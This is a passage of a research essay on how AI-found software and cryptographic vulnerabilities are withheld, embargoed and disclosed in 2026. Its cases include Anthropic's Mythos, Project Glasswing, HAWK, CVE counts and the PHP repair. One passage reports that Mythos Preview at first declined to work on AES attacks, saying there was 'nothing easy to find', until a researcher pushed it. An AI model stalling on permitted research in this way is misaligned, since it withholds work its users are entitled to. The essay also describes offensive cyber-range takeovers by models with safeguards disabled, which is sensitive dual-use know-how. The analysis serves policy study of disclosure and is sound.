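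Disclosure deadlines apply to flaws, so they do not limit this kind of delay. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the version then in force required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a model's risks within 30 days of some internal deployments. Counting from 24 February, that period ended on 26 March, 12 days before the system card appeared. The post also argues that giving the model to a few outside customers may have required Anthropic to publish the discussion immediately. Both arguments depend on how the policy is interpreted, but most of the industry has not promised anything as strict as even a disputed 30-day rule.

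### Reasons for withholding

Anthropic withheld Mythos because the skills that help defenders find flaws would also speed up attacks if everyone had the model, its system card explains. A footnote adds that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so the decision was voluntary. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other models caught up. Roughly 50 organisations received access, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and at first they had to keep their findings within the group. Anthropic later relaxed the rule on sharing, as The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports.

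The leaked draft also described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, two further reasons for a limited release that have little to do with safety. Anthropic might therefore have started with a small group of customers even if the model had been bad at hacking. The system card attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cyber abilities, which allows for other reasons.

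Unfixed flaws are a reason to withhold the details of each finding, but not the model itself or the totals.

A developer may also stay silent because it doesn't know whether its model's finding is correct. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that Mythos Preview devised on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin. The model's attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than before, but still far too slow to matter in practice. The model took about a week to produce the idea, and two researchers who were not cryptographers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it worked. Anthropic had also found attacks on shortened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, but described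 them only briefly because its work on them was unfinished.

Anthropic doesn't cite competition as a reason for secrecy, but the motive is easy to infer. A rival that learns a result is possible knows what to look for, and a description of the method saves it further work. Anthropic seems not to have worried much about this in the AES case, since it published its researcher's prompts and a record of the model's reasoning at the key step.

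Developers may also keep quiet about a dangerous ability because advertising it could prompt governments to act. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Anthropic had released its first Mythos-class model to the public three days before the order. A developer that saw this might well describe its next model more cautiously.

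### Reasons for advertising

The main stated reason for publicizing findings is to warn defenders. Carlini and colleagues expected models with similar abilities to become widely available and called on the industry to take urgent action. A company can't easily persuade thousands of others to change how they handle updates without showing evidence. Anthropic also hopes to shape policy. In its cryptography post, it asked academia, government and industry to help work out what researchers should do if a model breaks encryption people already rely on, and announced a workshop for academics.

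Commercial motives are mostly inferred, though the leak supplied some evidence of them. Nolan found plans for an invitation-only retreat at an English manor, where the heads of European companies would "experience unreleased Claude capabilities". Nolan described the event as part of Anthropic's effort to sell to large corporate customers. The documents show that Anthropic used unreleased models as an attraction, but not that it planned to demonstrate hacking.

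The restricted programme also gave valuable customers access to the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom among the launch partners. Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits and gave another $4 million to open-source security. This cost Anthropic money and helped secure important software, but it was also a very good way to get large companies used to an expensive product.

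Investors were another likely audience. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) pointed out in April that awe at Anthropic's technology would make the company more attractive if it went public, as rumoured. Anthropic went public in November, selling about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). There is less evidence about recruitment. Strong hacking results presumably help a developer hire researchers, but so would any other impressive result.

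### The charge of marketing

Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called the announcement "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. The comparison is unfair about the money, since the $100 million at launch consisted of credits that Anthropic gave to participants. OpenAI soon announced a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that it considered too dangerous to release publicly, as Schneier noted in April.

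Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, sees a routine that he sums up in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "Scare, hype, release." He traces it to 2019, when OpenAI initially held back its text generator GPT-2 as too dangerous. Several people who worked on that announcement later founded Anthropic. In *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (BBC Future, 2026), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that portraying AI as almost supernaturally dangerous makes people feel that only the companies can protect them.

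Defenders of Anthropic reply that the restriction cost it money. The podcaster Rob Wiblin suggested that releasing Mythos would probably have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, another forum post, objects that Wiblin gave no basis for the figure and hadn't considered that the model might not be ready. The leaked draft lends this objection some support. If a company couldn't yet have served a model widely, it gives up less revenue by restricting it than it appears to.

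Anthropic told the BBC that it had been clear about the issues, and it supplied blog posts in which other organisations supported its account of the model's abilities. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the subject in August, saying that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered on their big promises, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

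Outside support is good evidence of the model's ability, and the fixes that maintainers have since released strengthen that evidence. But outside support doesn't show the company's motive. A company can profit from a warning whether it is exaggerated or accurate, and in April outsiders had little means of telling which this one was. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that developers work with unreleased models for weeks before anyone else sees them, so they often warn about progress that the public and the government can't see.

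The critics have a better case about the timing of the public release. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) dates that release to 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement. In late May, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about 6% of the flaws it had reported, so maintainers had barely begun to use their head start. Marcus would have predicted this timing, but it is also roughly what one would expect if Anthropic had spent the two months building safeguards against misuse, as it said in April it was doing. Both explanations are probably partly right.

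### HAWK, a flaw that needed no patch

An attack on HAWK gives some idea of how long a developer waits when no users are at risk. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message or file, designed to resist future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, had advanced it in May 2026 to the third round of a competition. Nobody had deployed it, so there was nothing to patch.

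HAWK's security rests on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To get the secret key, an attacker must work out how one lattice was transformed into another. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would reduce this to a problem about half the size. Mythos Preview found the symmetry. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that recovering a HAWK-512 key can be reduced to finding the shortest steps between points in lattices of 257 dimensions.

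| Version | Earlier estimate of attack cost | New estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 2^26, or about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^42, or about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^106 times |

HAWK's designers proposed its two larger versions for real use, and both remain impractical to attack. They published a smaller version, HAWK-256, as a target for researchers. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's program should recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server.

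The model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find, develop and verify the attack. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June (it doesn't give the day) and published on 28 July, so they had between 28 and 57 days' notice. The newsletter Qtonic Quantum reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the public post, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post, on 29 July. They had concluded that any straightforward repair, such as doubling the scheme's parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

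The private notice period lasted between a third and two thirds of an ordinary 90-day disclosure window, even though no user was waiting for a fix. The publication lag, counted from the discovery, was longer. Anthropic says it used the time to consult academics, share advance copies with the US government and industry, and coordinate with the designers, who helped verify the result. It also released the AES paper on the same day, and the slow checking of the AES result may have delayed both releases. Patching is evidently only one source of delay, since checking a result and telling the right people first can easily take a developer a month or two on their own.

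Developers who delay publication risk losing credit for a finding. Van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing from the earlier work, and Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says three or four previous attacks had come very close. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later that week. If that person was working independently, Anthropic could have lost its claim to be first after a short further delay. Ducas draws a different lesson, that the final step is often easier than finding the right direction. On that view, the result is stronger evidence that AI can finish a promising line of attack than that it can start one.

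### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims by testing its models directly, but they depend on the developer for access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Under the terms set out in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

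OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire the following month. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The effect of a redaction depends on what the developer removes. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can break into 18 of 20 test networks. Readers still learn how capable the model is if the developer removes only the names of the programs it exploited, but they learn almost nothing if the developer removes the success rate. A delay leaves the result intact but adds to the capability lag, and a report that arrives 60 days late may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. The agreed scope of the evaluation can matter more than redaction or delay,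 because readers won't notice that a test is missing if nobody ran it.

Governments also test models in private. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration would not explain how the framework worked as of early November. American officials may therefore learn of a new offensive ability up to a month before the public does, but outsiders can't tell which abilities the officials look for or what they have found.

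The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes much more. On 1 December 2026 it released *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run that finished. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

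The institute also said the task was easier because it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The result is good evidence that the models can do original security research, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed against a company whose staff were monitoring its network.

The institute published this evidence after outsiders already had access to both models. Willison wrote about GPT-6 Astra's drawings of pelicans on 4 September, so that model had been available to outsiders for at least 88 days when the institute published. GPT-6.2 Astra was much newer. Outside testers published scores for it in November, and Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes a computer science paper, posted on 23 November, whose main ideas came from the model. Outsiders had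 therefore had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for at least 8 days, and probably not much more than a month.

With Mythos Preview, the order was reversed, and the public read about the model's abilities two months before it could use anything similar. OpenAI had acknowledged the danger by giving both Astra models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and the institute's findings support that rating. But for almost three months, the public could not find out what GPT-6 Astra could do to this network. The institute had removed safeguards that ordinary users still faced, so the delay exposed companies to less danger than the test result alone would suggest.

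### Successes and failures in the public record

Developers and researchers announce successes more readily than failures. Schneier and Lie called Anthropic's April examples "a highlight reel", because Anthropic had not said how often Mythos Preview flagged correct code as vulnerable. Other researchers had found that models able to detect nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent bugs in patched code. Anthropic has since published the share of findings that outside firms confirmed. This addresses much of the criticism, but only for the findings Anthropic chose to send to those firms.

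Costs are equally easy to misread. The run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because the full search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so $20,000 overstates the cost of finding this one flaw. Still, a reader who remembered only the $50 would underestimate the cost of the search by a factor of up to 400.

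Embargoes can make a stronger model look weaker than its competitor. Suppose two developers test their models on the same 100 programs. One model breaks into 5, and its developer publishes all 5 because the vendors fixed the flaws quickly. The other breaks into 60, but 57 of those flaws are still under embargo. Outsiders see 5 successes from the weaker model and 3 from the stronger one.

Fixed sets of tasks avoid much of this problem because readers know how many tasks a model attempted. In July, researchers from Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. The Hacker News reports that the five models tested broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier. The UK institute's report has a similar advantage because it includes a failure. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never took over the network, and readers can compare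 the newer models with that result.

Published failures can also mislead if the developer gave up early. When Anthropic first asked Mythos Preview to improve on known attacks against AES, the model refused to work on the problem and insisted that there was "nothing easy to find". If Anthropic had stopped there and reported the result, readers would reasonably have concluded that the model couldn't do this kind of research. Instead, a researcher sent a few blunt messages telling it to look for something new, and three days later it produced the key idea.

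Schneier and Lie want the law to require developers to disclose aggregate performance figures. For a search like the one in OpenBSD, these could include the total cost and the number of runs, confirmed flaws and false alarms. None of these figures would help an attacker find a particular flaw, so a developer could publish them as soon as the search ended, long before any embargo expired.

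## Findings kept confidential by security firms, clients and vendors

Many flaws that AI systems find have no disclosure deadline, because nobody has promised to publish them. A company that searches its own code, or pays someone to attack its systems, can usually keep the results confidential permanently.

### Where nobody has to publish

In a penetration test, a client pays a security firm to attack its systems and report what worked. The contract usually makes the report confidential. Most findings concern the client's own systems, such as a badly configured server, so nobody else needs to fix anything. But sometimes the tester finds a flaw in a product that many other companies use. Suppose a security firm had found the Larkspur flaw while testing a bank's website. The bank could have protected itself that afternoon by refusing pictures. Larkspur's maintainers and other users would have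 learned of the flaw only if the bank had let the firm report it.

Companies also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Some are private, meaning researchers join by invitation, and these commonly forbid publication without the company's consent. Researchers accept such terms because the bounties can be large. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes an AI system that found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows and earned $203,000 in bounties. At the time of writing, 23 of the flaws had CVE numbers. The developers published these totals, which a private programme might not have allowed.

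A vendor that runs AI on its own code has the most control over disclosure, because outsiders don't know the findings exist. It has little reason to announce a flaw found before the product ships, since no customer ever had the faulty version. At a July forum summarised by the CVE Program (2026), Ken Williams of Broadcom said that AI tools were producing far more findings, some of them in unreleased code. He added that companies may find a flaw internally and then receive the same finding from an outsider months later. Some internal findings therefore evidently stay unfixed or unpublished for months.

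Anthropic has published one figure that gives some indication of how many findings stay confidential. In the three weeks after it released Claude Security, a tool that companies use to scan their own code, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave only the total, so outsiders can't tell which programs had the flaws or how serious they were.

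The operator of a cloud service can fix a flaw on its own servers without customers having to install anything, so a CVE record is less useful and often there isn't one. Microsoft does publish some CVE records for its cloud services. According to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026), in March 2026 Microsoft credited XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, with finding three critical flaws in Microsoft's online services, two of them in Bing.

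| Channel | Who controls the finding | Who may publish | What usually becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The client | The client, or the tester with its consent | Nothing, or an anonymous case study |
| Private bug bounty | The company that pays | The company, or the researcher with its consent | At most a ranking or a total |
| Vendor's search of its own code | The vendor | The vendor | A fix, sometimes with a CVE record |
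| Cloud service | The provider | The provider, or an outside finder if the terms allow | Often nothing |

These are the usual arrangements, but individual contracts differ. There is no public count of flaws AI systems have found through penetration tests or private bounties.

### Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms

Project Glasswing's original partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" but that partners had asked for confidentiality protections, which became part of the agreements they signed.

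According to Quartz, the partners had worried about exposing sensitive findings and about attracting attackers if their participation became known. This is Anthropic's account of their motives, but it is plausible, since a bank has little to gain from announcing that a new model is finding vulnerabilities in its systems.

In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners reveal that they take part and share findings, tools, code and working methods with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they follow normal disclosure practice. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. His letter can't have caused the change, because Anthropic had begun telling partners about it the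 week before. But pressure had been building for some time. Tech Brew cites regulators' concern about the secrecy and rivals offering competing models to large organisations.

The new terms allow partners to share findings but don't require it. Under them, the original partners also still see each finding first, which The Next Web describes as the critics' main remaining objection. American banks with access did pass some findings to smaller banks without it.

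Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the programme, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, but it didn't name them. Outsiders who want to study the programme's effects therefore don't know whose vulnerability records to look at unless a partner comes forward.

### What the partners have published

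Mozilla announced the 271 fixes in Firefox 150 on 21 April, two weeks after the launch and before the May change. Sonatype's ledger lists about 40 CVE records for that release, three of which individually credited Anthropic. A search of the catalogue for Anthropic's name would have found about 1% of the fixes Mozilla had announced.

By mid-May, Palo Alto Networks had said it had been using Mythos Preview and other advanced models for over a month. Its latest release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Cisco published the specification of its own AI bug-finding system so that others could build a similar one. Cloudflare's results appeared in Anthropic's May update as two totals, 2,000 bugs and 400 of them of high or critical severity.

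Google confirmed that it was taking part but said less about what it had found. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reported that Chrome's CVE records for the year so far were up 563% on the same period of 2025. Garrity suspected that Google had used Mythos Preview and its own models but found no confirmation of which tools were involved. Most of the flaws fixed in a later Chrome update were reported internally, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026).

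The best evidence on the partners as a group is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an economist's study comparing 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' published vulnerabilities rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. For the average Glasswing firm, the number of internally found flaws it published each month rose from 4 before it got access to 32 afterwards.

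Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because most are much smaller and they disclose under different rules. The estimated increase was about 40%, and statistically weaker, when the comparison was with 26 large firms from other countries. That comparison had to stop in May because any of those firms might have been among the unnamed organisations that joined in June.

Mosk also measured how long CVE numbers stayed reserved before the record appeared. The median for Glasswing firms fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms weren't simply clearing out old reports. But a vendor that finds its own flaw can wait until the fix is ready before it reserves a number, so the median doesn't show how long the firms took to publish new discoveries, and there is no reliable figure for that lag.

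It is possible to estimate how much they had left unpublished. Anthropic said that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mosk's estimate implies the following number of extra disclosures from April to September:

36 per firm per month × 13 firms × 6 months ≈ 2,800

Even if all of those came from the first month's findings, more than 7,000 would have been missing from the catalogue at the end of September. The two figures don't cover the same organisations, since about 50 partners contributed to the 10,000. Some flaws were probably in internal systems that never get a CVE record, and some vendors put several flaws in one record. But the gap is large enough that most of the first month's findings probably had no separate public record half a year later.

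### Companies that sell AI discovery

A company that sells AI vulnerability discovery needs to show customers that its product works, but the flaws it finds for clients are confidential. XBOW dealt with this by entering its system in bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for other companies. The system submitted 1,060 reports and reached the top of the platform's US ranking.

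A ranking of this kind is decent evidence because the companies that receive the reports judge whether they are valid. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI can do in vulnerability research, notes that XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them and that companies had fixed 130 of the 1,060 by June 2025. But the ranking doesn't show how many false alarms the staff removed, how many targets the system attacked without success, or what the work cost.

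In April 2026, Sonatype found only three public CVE records that credited XBOW, all for Microsoft's online services. Many of XBOW's other reports probably concerned companies' own websites, which seldom get CVE records, so the low count doesn't mean those reports were worthless.

AISLE's work is easier to check because much of it concerns open-source software. In January 2026, the OpenSSL project, which maintains an encryption library used by much of the internet, published 12 vulnerabilities and credited AISLE with all of them. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), the company says its system does everything from scanning to checking the fix, while people choose the targets and supervise. It says staff also review the fixes and reports by hand on prominent projects, which "only rarely changes anything". The credits in OpenSSL's advisory support AISLE's claim that it found the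 flaws, but they don't show how much work its staff did.

AISLE's totals are harder to confirm than its individual findings. In April it claimed more than 180 CVE records, while Sonatype counted about 26. Sonatype's list appears to cover only 2026, which would explain part of the difference. By late July AISLE claimed more than 280 records across 78 projects.

AISLE gives that figure in its paper *HoF-Bench* (2026), which also turns 95 of the company's public findings into a test. A deliberately simple program using small, cheap models found up to 65 of them again. This is evidence that others could find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models. But the researchers had told the program which files to examine, and it wasn't the system that AISLE sells, so the test doesn't measure how often the commercial product misses a flaw or raises a false alarm.

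Potential customers and rivals would both want to know those rates and the cost of each confirmed finding, and a poor result could put buyers off. Neither company's public totals list flaws found for paying clients separately.

### Counting AI discoveries in CVE records

CVE records don't have to credit whoever found the vulnerability, whether a person or an AI. Syed checked all 4,889 records published in a two-week period of 2026 and found that 46.9% had the credits field filled in. Among the issuers, WPScan, which covers add-ons for the website software WordPress, filled it in for all 342 of its records. GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel left it empty in all 1,424 of theirs, which made up 29% of the total. A search of that field would therefore miss any AI discovery in those 1,424 records.

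Finders missing from CVE records are sometimes named elsewhere. GitHub displays their names on its own advisory pages but leaves them out of the CVE records. Mosk also gathered credits from vendors' advisories, bounty programmes and open-source databases, and could then name a finder for 73% of records. Even so, the Glasswing firms credited their own teams for only a fraction of the vulnerabilities they found internally.

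Analysts also have to decide what counts as an AI discovery. Naveen Sunkavally of the security firm Horizon3.ai used Claude to find a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Sonatype counted the flaw as an AI discovery, but an analyst who included only flaws found by a model alone might not.

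Several analysts have tried to count the records anyway:

- Sonatype required an explicit AI credit in the vendor's advisory, the CVE record or an authoritative post about the flaw.
- Kjoelen (2026), in *The Mythos Hype Index*, counted records since 2 February that explicitly credited a language model.
- Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, merged a list of Anthropic's findings with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative.
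- Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, used publicly attributed discoveries but didn't explain how the list was put together.
- Lbath and colleagues looked for records where the credits, or a list from an AI lab or vendor, named an AI system or its operator.

| Count | Date (2026) | Records attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | 22 April | 60–65 |
| Kjoelen | 12 May | Fewer than 200 |
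| Garrity | July | 1,061 |
| Verma | 29 July | 186 |
| Lbath and colleagues | 31 October | 2,290 since January |

The two July counts differ nearly sixfold, clearly more because of their choice of sources than because of the few weeks between them. The count by Lbath and colleagues is the most useful because it covers the whole catalogue and has a stated method. It includes 268 such records for all of 2025 and 2,290 for the first ten months of 2026, about 2.6% of the 89,749 records published in those ten months.

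They call their count a lower bound because most records don't name a tool. It could also include a few false positives, since a record that names an AI company may describe a flaw an employee found without AI.

One way to adjust for missing names is to assume that AI found the same share of flaws in records without a named finder. Lbath and colleagues report that 43% of the 2026 records name one, which gives:

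2,290 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 5,300

This figure is probably still too low, because vendors' internal teams often go uncredited and vendors seem to have gained the most from AI. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, compared with 1.6 times for those from third parties such as researchers and bounty programmes. The whole catalogue gained about 50,000 more records than in the same months of 2025. No study has established how much of that growth came from AI, but if it was even a quarter, AI would have found about 12,500 of the flaws.

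A low public count of AI-discovered vulnerabilities is weak evidence that developers have exaggerated how many they have found. Sonatype argued in April that Anthropic's claim of thousands of findings would prove inflated unless public AI discoveries rose about fifty-fold by September. But the count could have stayed low even if the claim was true, because vendors don't have to credit Claude.

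## How secrecy ends early, and the PHP vulnerabilities of 2026

An embargo works only while nobody outside it knows about the flaw. It can end early if someone else finds the flaw, someone who knows about it leaks it, or a change to the code reveals it. All three happened within six days in October 2026, as developers finished a ten-week private repair of PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites.

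### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that had been unknown to the vendors, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in open-source software and found that two or more parties had independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. For Android alone, the share was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

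Suppose a finder has 1,000 flaws under a 90-day embargo. The two studies imply very different numbers of rediscoveries:

RAND's rate: 1,000 × (1 − 0.943^(90/365)) ≈ 14

Android's rate: 1,000 × 0.20 = 200

Differences in what the two studies sampled help explain the gap. RAND's exploits came from people who wanted to keep them secret and had reason to prefer flaws that others would struggle to find. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate discoveries in products that many researchers were searching at once. A second finder who also reports a flaw privately does users no harm, but neither study measured how often attackers in particular find a flaw.

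Since then, the people who handle reports have come to expect more rediscovery. Project Zero, Anthropic and the Linux kernel's security team all gave this as a reason to keep flaws secret for less time. Garrity's 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them also suggest that rediscovery is becoming more common.

In the mailing-list discussion that Stanley started about dropping embargoes, a poster from a company called ROI AI disagreed, having "seen little evidence" of duplicates. The poster had sent a dozen or so findings to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. That is too small a sample to settle the matter. The maintainers' impressions don't settle it either, because they don't include a rate to compare with the 2017 figures.

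AI can raise the rediscovery rate because many people can now run the same model on the same code, though they won't necessarily find the same flaws. Suppose a search takes a thousand runs and costs $20,000, roughly like Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, and each run independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular flaw. A single run will almost certainly miss the flaw, but a thousand runs have a 63% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999^1000). If ten groups each pay for a thousand runs, at least one will almost certainly find it. On these assumptions, rediscovery depends mostly on how much other people spend searching the same program, so a flaw in PHP is much harder to keep secret than one in Larkspur.

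### What a rumour is worth

If an attacker has 500 programs to choose from and each search costs $20,000, searching them all would cost $10 million. If the attacker hears a rumour that a serious vulnerability in one particular program will soon be announced, they can search only that program and spend $20,000, even if the rumour contains no technical information.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, has described a case in which an AI agent needed only a rumour of a flaw to find it. If that becomes common, it will matter much less whether a leak reveals a flaw's details or only its existence. Project Zero's case for naming affected products soon after a report will also be weaker.

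### Leaks, and fixes that give the flaw away

A shorter embargo leaves less time for a leak but doesn't remove the risk. Dirty Frag, a Linux vulnerability, had an embargo of only five days, and it still ended early, on 7 May 2026. The Linux distributors' list would have allowed an embargo nearly three times as long.

The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about a flaw as well as how long they have to keep it secret. If 10 companies know and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, there is a 90% chance that the secret holds. With 100 companies, the chance falls to 37% (0.99^100). The 1% leak rate is invented, but the calculation illustrates a problem that coordinators face with widely used software. Each company they tell in advance can protect its customers on the day of disclosure, but could also leak the flaw before then.

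A fix can also reveal a flaw that nobody has leaked, because attackers can compare the old and new versions even if the project withholds the source code. Maintainers therefore have to develop fixes for serious flaws in private and release them everywhere at about the same time, which requires sharing them with many distributors beforehand.

### PHP's developers noticed the problem in 2024

In 2024, the security firm Quarkslab spent two months on PHP's first outside security audit in years. It had a first version of its report ready on 6 September, according to the version history in *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025).

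While fixing a problem the auditors had found, a developer contracted by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays for work on the language, noticed the first signs of the flaw that caused the emergency two years later. The auditors had not reported this flaw. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request used up PHP's memory allowance at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The team thought an attacker might be able to use this, but found no concrete way to do it, and other problems with a clear impact seemed more urgent.

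The security team drafted several repairs, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to knock a site offline, or requiring changes to many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so work stalled and restarted over several months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources. The team has since begun moving towards majority decisions.

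No disclosure deadline applied, because no outside finder had reported the problem. An outsider with a 90-day deadline might well have forced a decision by the spring of 2025, although it is harder to press maintainers about a flaw that nobody knows how to exploit. The published audit didn't help either, because Quarkslab removed the details of security issues from its report in February 2025 "until fixes are applied". The PHP Foundation announced the results that April in *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

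### Ten weeks of private repair

The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted security models. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported that an attacker could take over a PHP server without logging in. The cause was the memory problem from 2024.

Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the flaw, according to *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's account of the response. Calif also credited another researcher with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit, Greig (2026) notes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

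OpenAI reported the same underlying cause on the same day as Calif. On 24 August, Wiz, a cloud security company, reported further ways to exploit it, and OpenAI sent more on 18 September. Wiz also found a second flaw, in which PHP could keep using memory that belonged to an earlier visitor's request after a fatal error.

These reports are some of the best public evidence of rediscovery with AI, though accounts of them differ. The PHP Foundation says OpenAI's first report was independent, but Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI and Wiz later verified Calif's findings. Even if the Foundation is right, the two reports made on the same day are weaker evidence than they seem, because Calif was using OpenAI's model in OpenAI's programme. Wiz's report, 13 days after Calif's, is stronger evidence, and OpenAI itself says that Wiz discovered both flaws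 independently.

On the other hand, the Foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and it says the later reports, not that scan, made the danger clear. Either the model missed the problem or its output didn't convince anyone that the problem was urgent. Evidently, a scan by a strong model doesn't guarantee that a serious flaw gets fixed.

From 11 August, everyone at the Foundation who worked on security made the repair their top priority, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. They were also handling other reports. In the three and a half months after 1 July, the PHP security team published 15 CVE records and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections for their own users.

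The fix came 71 days after Calif's report, so it would have met an ordinary 90-day deadline with 19 days to spare. A 60-day window would have closed on 10 October, 11 days before the fix, and a 30-day window on 10 September, 41 days before it. PHP had several people working on the problem full-time and help from some of the richest companies in the industry. So the shorter deadlines that finders are adopting will sometimes expire before even a well-supported project can finish a fix, particularly when every possible repair breaks something.

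### The last six days

The release was planned for 22 October. The Foundation says coordination worked well until 20 October, but knowledge of the flaw had already begun to spread by then.

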